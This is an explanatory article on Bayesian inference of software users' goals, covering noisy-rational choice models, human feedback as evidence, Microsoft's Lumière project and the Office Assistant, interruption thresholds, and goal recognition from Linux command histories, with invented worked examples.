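# Inferring a user's goals from behaviour in software and from a teacher's feedback

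## The problem and the basic probability model

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. People do it all the time. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, note that even 18-month-old infants offer help to adults whose plans they have just watched fail. Computer scientists have tried for decades to give programs a similar ability, and the work goes by several names. Plan recognition looks for the plan behind a series of actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a numerical measure of what the person wants. Developers of chat assistants infer what people want from the ratings they give. Most of these efforts assume a model of how a person with a given goal would act, then reason backwards from the actions to the goal.

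A spreadsheet user has a column of twelve monthly sales figures. She selects the column, opens the Insert menu, closes it and opens the Data menu. She may want a total, a chart, or the rows in a different order. A program that could infer her goal might offer the right command, but its only evidence is her clicks.

### Bayes' rule for a sequence of actions

Suppose that, of all the users who select such a column, 50% want a total, 30% want to sort and 20% want a chart. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) These proportions are the prior, the probability of each goal before the user's next action. The likelihood is the probability of the observed action under each goal. Suppose the user opens the Insert menu next, and that the probability of this is 0.6 for a user who wants a chart and 0.1 for a user with either of the other goals. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.12 for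 the chart, 0.05 for the total and 0.03 for sorting. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.2, gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after the click: 60% chart, 25% total and 15% sort.

Then she opens the Data menu. If a user who wants to sort opens it with probability 0.6, and a user with either of the other goals opens it with probability 0.1, the same calculation gives a probability of 51% for sorting, 34% for the chart and 14% for the total. A program that offered help after the first click would have offered help with the wrong task.

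For a goal g and a sequence of actions a₁ to aₙ, taken in situations s₁ to sₙ, Bayes' rule reads:

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total over all goals turns the results into probabilities.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) justifies multiplying the probabilities of the steps by assuming that the person follows a fixed rule of behaviour, one that does not change with time or with what she did and saw earlier. The spreadsheet user breaks this assumption. She may well have opened the Data menu because she had not found what she wanted in the Insert menu. The usual repair is to count "has already looked in the Insert menu" as part of the situation. The probabilities can then be multiplied again, but there are many more situations to keep track of.

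The greater difficulty is getting probabilities like 0.6 and 0.1. A developer can estimate them by counting what past users did, if there were enough users and someone recorded what they wanted. Otherwise the developer needs a theory of how people choose.

### States, actions, values and policies

The theory uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how an agent can learn to collect reward. A state is the situation at one moment, here the contents of the sheet plus whatever is selected or open. An action is something the person can do in that state, such as opening a menu. A policy is her rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function represents what she wants by assigning a number to each state (in some versions, to each action as well).

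A person opens the Data menu because of what she can do next, not because opening it is useful in itself. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is therefore the immediate reward plus the reward she can expect later if she takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Many models multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that distant ones count for less.

Suppose that the user receives a reward of −1 for each time step until the task is finished, that each click takes one step, and that sorting takes three clicks: open the Data menu, choose Sort, confirm. If she wants to sort, opening the Data menu has value −3. Opening the Insert menu first has value −5, since she must open it, close it and then make the same three clicks. A model of choice has to turn this difference of 2 into probabilities of opening each menu.

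A goal in the ordinary sense is a very simple reward function that singles out the states in which the wanted result holds. A fuller reward function can express that the user wants the rows sorted, would rather keep the header in place and cares little about the colours. Ramachandran and Amir put their prior and posterior over whole reward functions, because behaviour is rarely consistent with only one. In their four-state example, a person keeps returning to the same loop of states, and a high reward at any one of three of them would explain it. Formal proofs establish how far this ambiguity goes and what no amount of behaviour can settle. A program can often act without resolving the ambiguity. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, to keep its average loss as low as possible, an assistant should plan for the mean of the posterior, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted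 by their probability.

### Noisy-rational choice

If people always took the best action, inference would be simple and brittle. One click on the Insert menu would rule out sorting for good. The standard remedy is to assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / [sum of exp(β × Q(s, b)) over all available actions b]

Q is the value of the action for someone who has goal g, and β is the rationality parameter. Researchers call this model noisy-rational choice, Boltzmann rationality or the softmax rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that every action is equally likely at β = 0, and that the probability of taking the best action approaches 1 as β grows towards infinity. With β = 1 and only the two menus available, the user who wants to sort opens the Data menu 88% of the time, because the odds are exp(2), or about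 7.4 to 1.

The rule goes back to the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on the other options available. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on models of human behaviour for robotics, traces the steps from this axiom to the rule. The axiom implies that each option has a positive weight and that people choose each option with probability proportional to its weight. Making the weight an exponential function of reward gives the rule above.

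Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses an argument of Luce's to explain why the model is exponential. It assumes that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values. The odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, so adding differences in value has to multiply odds. The only increasing functions that do this are exponentials. The argument needs at least three options, because many other curves would work with two. It also holds only if choices obey the axiom. Luce wanted to describe people, whereas Pitis uses the axiom to prescribe how an artificial agent should choose, and his theorem is not evidence that spreadsheet users choose this way.

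Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning adopted the same form twice within two years. Ramachandran and Amir chose it as a likelihood that is easy to work with and grows with the value of the action. They call β α and describe it as the degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose well. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to give every route a driver might take a probability, such that the average route had the same mix of road types and turns as the routes real drivers took. Of the many sets of probabilities that meet this condition, they picked the one with maximum entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond the condition. The probability of a route turned out to be exponential in its reward.

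One version applies the exponential to each action, and the other applies it to the whole route. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turning. The action-by-action rule splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The whole-route rule gives each a third. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two rules on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 7,403 trips held back for testing. The most likely route under the whole-route rule covered 78.8% of the distance the driver drove, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action rule and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The difference between the two exponential rules is statistically significant but small, and the larger gain came from learning what the drivers cared about.

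Neither version can measure β separately from the values, because doubling every value and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. As Pitis stresses, choices determine only the product of the two. Saying that a user "has a β of 3" is therefore meaningless without a unit of value, which in the menu example is one click.

Luce's axiom also has a well-known flaw, which is serious in software, of counting duplicate actions as separate options. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which paraphrase each other. The rule gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability and the other reply 9%, even though there are only two distinct replies. Spreadsheets often offer several ways to run the same command. If a user can sort from a menu, a toolbar button, a right-click list and a keyboard shortcut, but can filter from only one place, the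 rule predicts sorting four times as often as filtering, even when both are equally useful to the user. One fix is to group similar actions and model the person as choosing a group, then an action within it, but someone has to decide which actions count as similar.

### A worked example

A user has one of two goals, with equal prior probability, and can choose action A or B. A is better than B by 1 under the first goal and worse by 1 under the second. The program observes the user choose A, then B, then A.

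With β = 1, a user with the first goal picks A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27. With β = 3, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Each choice of A multiplies the odds of the first goal by exp(β), and each choice of B divides them by the same factor.

| Observed actions | Posterior of first goal, β = 1 | Posterior of first goal, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| A, B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
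| A, B, A | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| A, A, A | 0.95 | 0.9999 |

If the first goal is the true one, the B in the middle was a slip. At β = 1, such slips happen about one time in four, and the B moves the odds by a factor of 2.7. At β = 3, they happen about one time in twenty, and the B moves the odds by a factor of 20. The next A then moves them all the way back. Both columns use the same clicks, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from how reliable the developer assumed the user to be.

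Suppose the user's true β is 1 but the program assumes 3. After A, B, A it reports 95% confidence in the first goal but is right only 73% of the time. If it interrupts people whenever its confidence passes 90%, more than a quarter of the interruptions that follow this sequence will be mistaken. If the assumed β is too low, the program is underconfident. The bottom row shows that at β = 1 it needs three actions in a row toward the same goal to reach the confidence that a single action gives it at β = 3.

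### Three kinds of departure from ideal behaviour

The rule treats every departure from the best action as random. People depart from the best action for at least three reasons, and randomness describes only the first well.

Random slips, such as hitting the icon next to the intended one, don't consistently favour any one goal, so their effects average out over many actions. In the worked example at β = 1, a user with the first goal will on average choose A about fifteen times and B about five times in twenty actions, and the posterior probability of that goal will then be very close to 1.

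Limited planning and limited knowledge work differently. A user who wants to sort might believe that the command is in the Insert menu. She opens that menu, finds nothing, and tries it again a minute later. Her clicks make sense given what she believes, but they are all evidence for the wrong goal. In the terms of the example, she chooses B three times while holding the first goal, and the posterior probability of that goal falls to 5% at β = 1 and to about 0.01% at β = 3. Lowering β only slows this error, and observing more of her clicks makes it worse.

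Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the noise assumption leaves out the difficulty of planning, which leads people to backtrack or get stuck. They propose modelling the planning instead of adding noise to the result. How much this matters depends on how limited the person is. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents in randomly generated problems, including one kind of agent that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. Their method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier one that assumed perfect behaviour. But they set the look-ahead only slightly short of the full horizon, which is a mild handicap compared with that of a new user who doesn't know where the commands are.

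Systematic bias is a tendency to err in one direction that persists even when the person has the information she needs. For example, some users accept whichever suggestion is at the top of a list. A program that applies the noisy-rational rule will treat each acceptance as evidence that the user values that suggestion, and will grow more certain every time. If the program's model included the habit, the same clicks would be almost no evidence of the user's goal, because a user with this habit would make them whatever her goal was. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes this criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its output. The paper argues that a single fixed β treats every departure from rational choice as uniform random noise.

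A user may open the wrong menu because of a slip, a false belief about where the command is, or a habit, and one click seldom shows which. The software should ignore a slip, correct a false belief by explaining where the command is, and disregard that kind of click altogether if it is a habit.

### A teacher's feedback as evidence

Sometimes the program acts and the person responds. For example, the program sorts the rows, and the user presses a thumbs-up button or undoes the change. The program still has to infer the user's hidden goal, but the observation is now a judgement of the program's behaviour. Bayes' rule has the same form, with P(feedback | behaviour, goal) in place of P(action | state, goal), so the developer needs a model of how people give judgements.

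The simplest model treats feedback as reward, +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and has the program collect as much as it can. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue against taking feedback so literally. They treat nearly everything a person does towards a robot as a noisy-rational choice from a set of options, many of which the robot never observes. To use this model, a designer has to specify the options and the robot behaviour each one stands for. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so switching it off is evidence that she prefers a halted robot to whatever it was about to do. A choice between two answers, the usual material for training chat assistants, fits the model without adjustment.

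Praise takes more care. Studies of human teachers have found that people reward and punish according to how well the learner does relative to what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore let praise stand for what the robot did and punishment for what the teacher had expected it to do:

P(praise) = exp(β × reward of what it did) / [exp(β × reward of what it did) + exp(β × reward of what the teacher expected)]

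Suppose the program's sorting job is worth 2 to the user and β is 1. She praises it with probability 0.73 if she expected something worth 1, but with probability 0.27 if she expected something worth 3. A program that took her feedback as a direct rating of the work would draw opposite conclusions in the two cases, even though the work is the same. To interpret the feedback correctly, it must estimate her expectations, which it cannot observe directly either.

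Expectations are only one hidden influence on feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe feedback as a measurement that depends on the state of the person, the interface and the learner. A tired user may stop pressing buttons, and a user with only two buttons cannot report that the sort was right but the header moved. The three kinds of departure also apply to feedback, since a teacher can press the wrong button, misunderstand what the program did, or be generous to everyone.

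A program can combine actions and judgements by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind of evidence. For the user who produced A, B, A, the odds of the first goal at β = 1 are 2.7 to 1. The program acts on that goal and she praises it. If users praise a correct guess with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, the odds triple and the posterior rises from 0.73 to 0.89. Jeon and colleagues ran simulated experiments in which the learner asked for whichever kind of evidence it expected to be most informative. They found that demonstrations were best at the start, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

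The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the goal is fixed. A user who misunderstands what "sort" does may click the wrong command and praise the wrong result, and the program would count that one misunderstanding as two separate pieces of evidence. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person can infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

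## Microsoft's Lumière project and the Office Assistant

By the mid-1990s Microsoft Office had more commands than most of its users could find. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, recalls in "042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown", a chapter of his memoir *Hardcore Software*, that customers often wrote in to ask for features the product already had. Most workplaces relied on one colleague who had mastered the software, and Microsoft wanted the program itself to provide that kind of help.

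Microsoft's research division started the Lumière project in 1993. It used Bayesian inference to work out what a software user was trying to do and whether they wanted help. In *The Lumière Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) describe a prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel, which they showed to the Office division in January 1994. The Office Assistant, which descended from this prototype, shipped in January 1997. Most people remember it as Clippy, an animated paper clip.

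Horvitz and colleagues distinguish goals from needs. A goal is the task the user is working on, and a need is information or an automated action that would save her time or effort. Someone who wants a chart and knows how to make one has a goal but no need for help.

### Hidden experts

The researchers first had people make the inferences, to find out how hard it would be. They ran Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of a computer. Participants with varying experience of Excel worked through spreadsheet tasks, believing that an experimental help system was tracking them and would occasionally offer advice on a second monitor. The advice came from experts in another room, out of earshot, who could see the participant's screen but did not know the tasks. Participants and experts both thought aloud while cameras recorded them.

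The experts could recognise goals, but with difficulty. They were usually unsure what the user wanted and whether advice would help, and sometimes the answer came to them suddenly after some confusion. Bad advice caused problems because participants read it carefully, even though they knew the system was experimental, and often began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right, and gave more advice based on the same guess.

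An invented example using Bayes' rule shows what went wrong. Suppose an expert thinks the user is equally likely to want a chart or a total. He suggests the chart feature, and she opens it. If users who want a chart open the feature unprompted with probability 0.6, and other users with probability 0.1, an expert who ignores the effect of his suggestion will raise the probability that she wants a chart from 50% to 86%. But people try what the screen suggests. If the suggestion raises the two probabilities to 0.7 and 0.5, her click raises the probability that she wants a chart to only 58%. An assistant that leaves its own advice out of its model of the user will therefore overestimate how strongly her click supports its guess.

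With practice, the experts learned to give advice sparingly, break it into small steps and phrase it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). The conditional wording let users with a different goal dismiss the advice at once.

### From clicks to evidence

Excel could not report what its users did, so the researchers needed its developers to make a special version that reported menu visits, dialog boxes opening and closing, and the selection of cells, rows, columns and charts. The researchers still had to adapt their definitions of evidence to the events this version reported.

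A single event of this kind means little, so the team wrote a small language for combining events into patterns. Rate(x, t) counts how often event x occurs within t seconds or commands. Seq(x₁, …, xₙ, t) detects events that occur in a given order within t, and TightSeq does the same but allows no other events in between. Dwell(t) detects a period of at least t seconds without any action. Designers could build new patterns from old ones and gave them names such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". Microsoft's patent on the system, *Intelligent user assistance facility*, describes a user who selects a bar chart and then does nothing for more than ten seconds, which might mean that she doesn't know how to change it.

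The language also let designers define saving from the toolbar and saving from the keyboard as the same event, which avoids the problem duplicate commands cause for noisy-rational choice. The system could lengthen or shorten its time limits to match the user's usual pace, so that a slow worker's ordinary rhythm did not look like a series of pauses.

From the Wizard of Oz studies the team drew six classes of evidence:

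- Search: exploring several menus, scrolling through text, or clicking on parts of the screen that do nothing.
- Focus of attention: selecting an object or staying on one part of a document.
- Introspection: a sudden pause, or a marked slowing down, after a period of activity.
- Undesired effects: undoing an action, or closing a dialog box soon after opening it without using it.
- Inefficient command sequences: doing in many steps what a shortcut would do in one.
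- Content: features of the document itself and how the user works with them.

The early prototypes concentrated on the first five, because using the content of a document would have required detailed modelling of common-sense knowledge.

### The Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In a small example network from Horvitz and colleagues, the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether she needs help. A user who needs help is more likely to pause and to search through several menus. A distracted user is also more likely to pause, so a pause alone doesn't show that she needs help.

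Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user pauses with probability 0.6 if she needs help and 0.3 if she does not, and that she searches the menus with probability 0.5 if she needs help and 0.05 if she does not. The pause doubles the odds that she needs help, and the menu search multiplies them by ten. If a novice with a hard task needs help 40% of the time, a pause and a menu search raise the probability to 93%. For an expert with an easy task, who needs help 5% of the time, the same behaviour raises it to 51%.

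For Lumière, experts estimated the probabilities of the evidence directly, without calculating the value of opening a menu as the noisy-rational model requires. This works well when a user keeps looking for a command in the wrong place, which the noisy-rational model handles badly. Lumière could treat her repeated visits to the same menu as evidence that she was lost.

This approach requires someone to supply all the numbers, and any mistakes in them directly affect the posterior. The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems, spread over much of the program. Horvitz and colleagues were already studying ways to learn such models from logs of user activity, as later systems did.

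### Old evidence, experience and words

Multiplying the probabilities of a series of actions assumes that the goal stays the same throughout. But Excel users move from one task to another, and a menu search from ten minutes ago may concern a problem they have since solved. The researchers considered networks with a separate goal variable for each moment, linked to the one before, but these are much harder to compute with. The prototype instead used a single variable for the current goal and gave evidence less weight as it aged.

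For selected kinds of evidence, the experts specified a horizon, which is the number of actions or the length of time during which the evidence keeps its full weight. After the horizon, the probability of the observation under each goal moves towards the probability of not having made the observation at all. The experts chose the shape of this decay, and for exponential decay they gave a half-life counted in user actions. With half-life h, the probability n actions after the horizon is:

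P(observation | goal) = P(not seen | goal) + [P(just seen | goal) − P(not seen | goal)] × 2^(−n/h)

In the example above, a fresh menu search multiplies the odds of needing help by 10. With a half-life of five actions, this factor falls to 3 one action after the horizon and to 1 after five actions, when the search is no longer evidence. It then keeps falling towards 0.5, the factor for a user who has not searched. The evidence therefore fades much faster than the word "half-life" might suggest.

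A user's experience changes more slowly than her goals, so Lumière stored it between sessions. Users could state their level of expertise. The system also recorded key tasks they had completed and help topics they had read, and used this record to adjust the probabilities it assigned to their needs. During a session, it counted how often each problem seemed likely but the user did not read about it. At the end of the session, it suggested those topics for later reading.

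Users could also type a question. Heckerman and Horvitz (1998), in *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries*, describe this part of the system. People who wanted help with "a graph" had been finding nothing, because Excel's help index listed only the word "chart". The new method computed the probability of each goal g from the words in the question:

P(g | question) ∝ P(g) × [product of P(t | g) over known terms t in the question] × [product of 1 − P(t | g) over known terms t not in it]

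The method makes three crude assumptions: that the user has only one problem, that word order doesn't matter, and that the terms are independent once the goal is fixed. Experts estimated P(t | g), the probability of term t given goal g, for the pairs they considered relevant. Every other pair got a small default probability, so that one unexpected word could not rule out a goal. Later versions distinguished "a chart", which the user probably wants to create, from "this chart", which already exists.

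The Excel prototype recognised about 600 terms. When the user typed a question, the prototype combined the probabilities from her words with those from her actions by weighted multiplication.

Microsoft released the word-based method on its own in Office 95, under the name Answer Wizard. The model for Microsoft Word had over 1,000 topics, 5,000 terms and 145,000 links between them. One full-time expert could complete about 40 topics a week, so the Word model alone would have taken one person at least 25 weeks.

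Heckerman and Horvitz also report that, before release, the developers required it to put a good answer among its top five suggestions for at least 99% of a set of test questions, which they had gathered from online forums, email and usability studies. In a study of real users with intermediate skills, the right topic appeared in the top five only about 75% of the time. These users saw pictures of the tasks so that written instructions would not influence their wording. They recognised the right topic in about 75% of the cases where it appeared, and those who picked it nearly always understood that it applied. Overall, they succeeded about 55% of the time, with up to four attempts at each question. Many failures came from people who typed a single vague word.

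These results cover typed questions only. Horvitz and colleagues report no accuracy figures for inference from actions. They show that the system could run inside a real spreadsheet program, but not how often its leading guess was right or whether, for example, users needed help 80% of the time when it calculated an 80% probability that they did.

### When to interrupt

Lumière calculated the probability that the user wanted help at that moment and, separately, the probability that she needed help with each topic. When the probability that she wanted help passed a threshold, a small window appeared with the most likely topics. In one demonstration, this happened after the user had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused.

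The window included a slider, which the researchers called a volume control, for raising or lowering the threshold. Horvitz explains on the web page *Lumiere Project* that the window did not interrupt typing and that it disappeared with the words "Sorry for the Bother" if the user ignored it. The system made no further offer until the most likely topics had changed.

Where should the threshold be? Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derives it from four utilities, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how good each outcome is for the user. The program can offer help or stay silent, and she may or may not want help. If p is the probability that she wants it, the expected utilities are:

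Help: p × u(help, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(help, unwanted)

Silence: p × u(silence, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(silence, unwanted)

The threshold p* is the probability at which the two are equal. Let H be the harm of unwanted help, u(silence, unwanted) − u(help, unwanted), and let B be the benefit of wanted help, u(help, wanted) − u(silence, wanted). Then:

p* = H / (H + B)

Suppose that wanted help has a utility of 1, unwanted help 0.2, missed help 0.6 and rightly staying silent 1. Compared with staying silent, unwanted help loses 0.8 and wanted help gains 0.4, so the program should offer help only if the probability p that the user wants it is above 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67. At p = 0.5, help has an expected utility of 0.6 and silence 0.8. At p = 0.8, help has 0.84 and silence 0.68.

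The threshold should rise to 0.71 if the user is concentrating hard and unwanted help is worth 0 to her. It should fall to 0.5 if she is in a hurry and not getting help she wants is worth only 0.2.

Horvitz also considers asking the user whether she wants help. Asking usually does less harm than giving unwanted help, but it is less useful than giving wanted help without asking. If asking is worth 0.9 when she wants help and 0.6 when she does not, the program should stay silent when the probability that she wants help is below 0.57, ask when it is between 0.57 and 0.8, and help without asking when it is above 0.8.

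All of this depends on accurate probabilities. If the program calculates 70% when the true figure is 50%, its estimate will pass the 67% threshold and it will interrupt. The user will then get an average of 0.6 instead of the 0.8 she would have got if it had stayed silent. Without accuracy figures for Lumière, nobody can say how often such errors would have occurred.

Horvitz applied the method in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook that offered to schedule the meetings people mentioned in their messages. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user would want her calendar. If the program could not identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left her to finish the scheduling. Users spent longer on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer to offer it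 for those messages.

### What Microsoft shipped

The 1997 Office Assistant kept the Bayesian models and extended them to many more goals, but it dropped much of what made the prototype sensitive to the individual user. Horvitz and colleagues list the differences:

| | Excel prototype | Office Assistant, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | About 40 problems | Up to thousands in each application |
| Evidence from actions | Combinations of events over time | A few simple actions, and only the most recent |
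| User's experience | Stored between sessions | Not considered |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Interpreted from the words alone |
| Unprompted help | When the probability of need passed the user's threshold | None from the Bayesian model |

The Assistant gained detailed information about the current document and view, but its Bayesian suggestions appeared only when the user asked for help. In their abstract on Microsoft's website, Horvitz and colleagues accordingly claim only that Lumière was the basis for "components of" the Assistant.

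Users, however, remember help that they did not ask for. According to Horvitz's web page, it came from a fairly simple set of rules that the Office team added to bring the character forward with tips. The researchers worried that these would distract people, and hoped that later versions would use the researchers' method for deciding when to interrupt.

The most notorious tip fits this explanation. When someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant appeared and offered help writing a letter. Sinofsky calls this "the mistake". Anyone who accepted got a complicated series of options, most of which people never used.

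The guess about the user's goal was nearly always right, since someone who types "Dear Anna" is probably writing a letter. But few people who write letters need help with them, and the rule did not account for this. With the utilities above, offering help would make sense only if two-thirds of letter writers wanted it.

Sinofsky puts some of the blame on the Bayesian method as well. He writes that it proved inadequate because Office had too many commands and the program had too many decisions to make. He also resented the Microsoft researcher behind the Bayesian technology telling *The Economist* that the trouble came from using too little of it. Both men had reputations to protect, and Sinofsky's account does not separate the simple rules from the Bayesian model, whereas Horvitz's web page does. The 1998 paper does not mention the rules, but it states that the product never offered unprompted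 help based on the user's inferred needs. The paper appeared about eighteen months after the release and is specific about what Microsoft left out, so it is the better evidence on that point. If it is right, the product did not use the expected-utility threshold, so the Assistant's unpopularity is little evidence of whether the threshold would have worked.

### Why users disliked it

For his undergraduate thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Stanford student Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different assistants. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports that he considered the Assistant's main fault to be its unprompted offer to help write a letter. He concluded that an assistant should leave users feeling in control and follow ordinary etiquette, and that Clippy did neither. Some of the people he studied found it helpful or entertaining.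 Swartz adds in his abstract that labels and appearance also affect how people respond, so the dislike was not only a reaction to bad guesses.

According to SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a piece by historians of computing, experienced users found the Assistant condescending and new users tired of seeing the same suggestion repeatedly. The piece also cites Chris Pratley, a Microsoft engineer, who said that the design suited first-time use best. Test sessions mostly capture first encounters, which may explain why the problem was hard to see in advance. Horvitz's page reports more than 25,000 hours of usability testing for Office 97, and Sinofsky recalls that test users praised the Assistant more often than people would now believe. Microsoft had also left out the prototype's stored profile, the feature best suited to detecting that a user had become more experienced.

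Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor whose research had influenced the Assistant's design, thought that better manners could have saved it. He tried a version that sided with the user against a common enemy, Microsoft, without fundamentally changing the software, and writes that nearly everyone who tried it was delighted. If he is right, users will tolerate weak inference from a character they like. But this is Nass's account of his own idea, and it describes reactions to a demonstration, so users might have tired of this version as they did of the original. Microsoft did not adopt it. The company turned the Assistant off by default in 2001 (Fortune, 2016) and retired it in 2007.

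### Inferring how the user feels about help

Lumière's users set a slider to show how much interruption they would tolerate. Hui and Boutilier (2006), in *Who's Asking For Help?*, proposed that the program should infer this too. They built a text editor that could suggest completions for the word a user was typing. Its Bayesian network included the user's frustration and need for help, both of which could change from minute to minute, and four lasting traits: her tendencies to become frustrated, to need help, to get distracted and to work independently. The first two traits had two levels each and the others had three, which gave 36 types of user.

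The program inferred the user's type and mood from behaviour such as rapid clicking, erasing many characters, pausing, and accepting or ignoring suggestions. It then estimated how likely the user was to accept a suggestion, and offered one only if the expected reward from acceptance outweighed the expected penalty for rejection. Both depended on the user's probable type and mood. The program might therefore respond differently to two people who pause in the same way if one has been accepting suggestions and the other has been clicking rapidly.

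In simulations, the program identified the correct type in all 36 cases, after 20 to 150 words of text. Hui and Boutilier compared their policy with a simpler one that made any suggestion whose estimated quality was high enough. Their policy did better for 17 types, about equally well for 12 and slightly worse for 7. However, the simulated users behaved exactly as the program's model assumed, so the results show only that the inference works in the easier case, when the model is right.

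They also show that a program can annoy a person while learning what she wants. For one simulated user who was highly independent and easily frustrated, constant suggestions scored an average of −10.89 per step, the adaptive policy scored −1.89, and never making suggestions scored 0. The adaptive policy scored below 0 because it had to make unwanted suggestions to find out that this user preferred to be left alone.

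Hui and Boutilier collected data from 45 people to estimate the model's probabilities, then tried four policies on four new participants. To make the task difficult, they asked everyone to type on a Dvorak keyboard, which has an unfamiliar arrangement of letters. Three of the four liked constant suggestions best. The fourth preferred constant suggestions or none at all, because he couldn't predict when the adaptive programs would offer a suggestion. Participants felt that the suggestions saved time, but they typed fastest without any and slowest with constant ones. Technical delays also slowed the adaptive program, and four participants are too few to show which policy is better.

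In the pilot, the program correctly inferred that all four participants were dependent and needed help, yet it still withheld suggestions they wanted. Hui and Boutilier had fixed the rewards and penalties for each type in advance, and these did not match what the participants cared about. Hui and Boutilier concluded that the program would have to learn each person's rewards and penalties as well as their type.

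## Recognising what Linux users want from their commands

Experts estimated Lumière's probabilities by hand. Estimating them by counting what people do requires records that include each person's goal, and such records are rare. The UCI Machine Learning Repository holds the command histories of eight Unix users, covering up to two years, but they don't include the users' goals. Neal Lesh, at the University of Washington, solved this by giving students tasks so that their goals were known, but his Unix corpus has only 59 successful sessions and 11 goals.

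Nate Blaylock and James Allen built a larger collection in the same way at the University of Rochester. The university's *Linux Plan Corpus* page dates it to 2003. Blaylock's *Towards Tractable Agent-based Dialogue* (2005) describes how they collected it and how well a program trained on it could recognise people's goals.

### Tasks with a known goal

The volunteers were students, faculty and staff of the computer science department. They worked in a Linux shell, where users type commands instead of choosing them from menus. A program picked one of 19 types of goal at random, filled in the details and displayed the task in English, for example "find a file that ends in '.txt'". It created new directories and files for each session so that returning volunteers could not rely on remembering where things were. It recorded every command and its output. The rules banned scripts and putting more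 than one command on a line, so that each line would correspond to one action.

The goal is therefore known, but it is less certain whether the volunteer achieved it. A session ended when the volunteer typed "success" or "fail", and the program did not check the answer. Blaylock found that several people had misunderstood the task and wrongly reported success, though he thinks this was uncommon.

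The volunteers completed 547 sessions. Blaylock removed 86 that they reported as failures and four in which they claimed success without entering a valid command. The remaining 457 sessions averaged 6.1 commands each. The raw records contained 122 types of command, many of them typing errors such as `ld` for `ls`, and 43 remained after cleaning.

### Counting which command follows which

For each goal, the recogniser counts how often each command comes directly after each other command. Dividing these counts by the totals gives the probabilities in this version of Bayes' rule:

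P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | start, g) × P(a₂ | a₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | aₙ₋₁, g)

P(g) is the share of training sessions with goal g. The formula is a bigram model, meaning that it treats the previous command as the user's whole situation and ignores earlier ones. It contains no values and no rationality parameter, because the counts already include people's mistakes. If users who want to find a file often start with the wrong command, the model will learn to predict that mistake.

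Suppose there are only two goals and, using invented counts, 60 training sessions for moving files and 40 for checking how much space a file uses. A user types `ls`, which lists files, then `cd`, which switches to another directory, then `mv`, which moves files. In the training data, 30 of the 60 moving sessions and 30 of the 40 checking sessions began with `ls`. Of the commands that came directly after `ls`, 20 out of 100 were `cd` in the moving sessions, and 20 out of 50 were `cd` in the checking sessions.

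| Command | Probability if moving files | Probability if checking space | Posterior of moving files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 60% |
| `ls` | 30/60 = 0.5 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 50% |
| `cd` | 20/100 = 0.2 | 20/50 = 0.4 | 33% |
| `mv` | 10/50 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 1/200 = 0.0025 | 98% |

For the last entry under checking space, the plain count is zero because nobody in those 40 sessions typed `mv` directly after `cd`. Multiplying by zero would rule out the goal for good, so the recogniser instead takes the overall frequency of `mv` in those sessions, here 1 command in 200, and multiplies it by a penalty, here 0.5. If a command never occurred with that goal, the recogniser uses a very small fixed probability.

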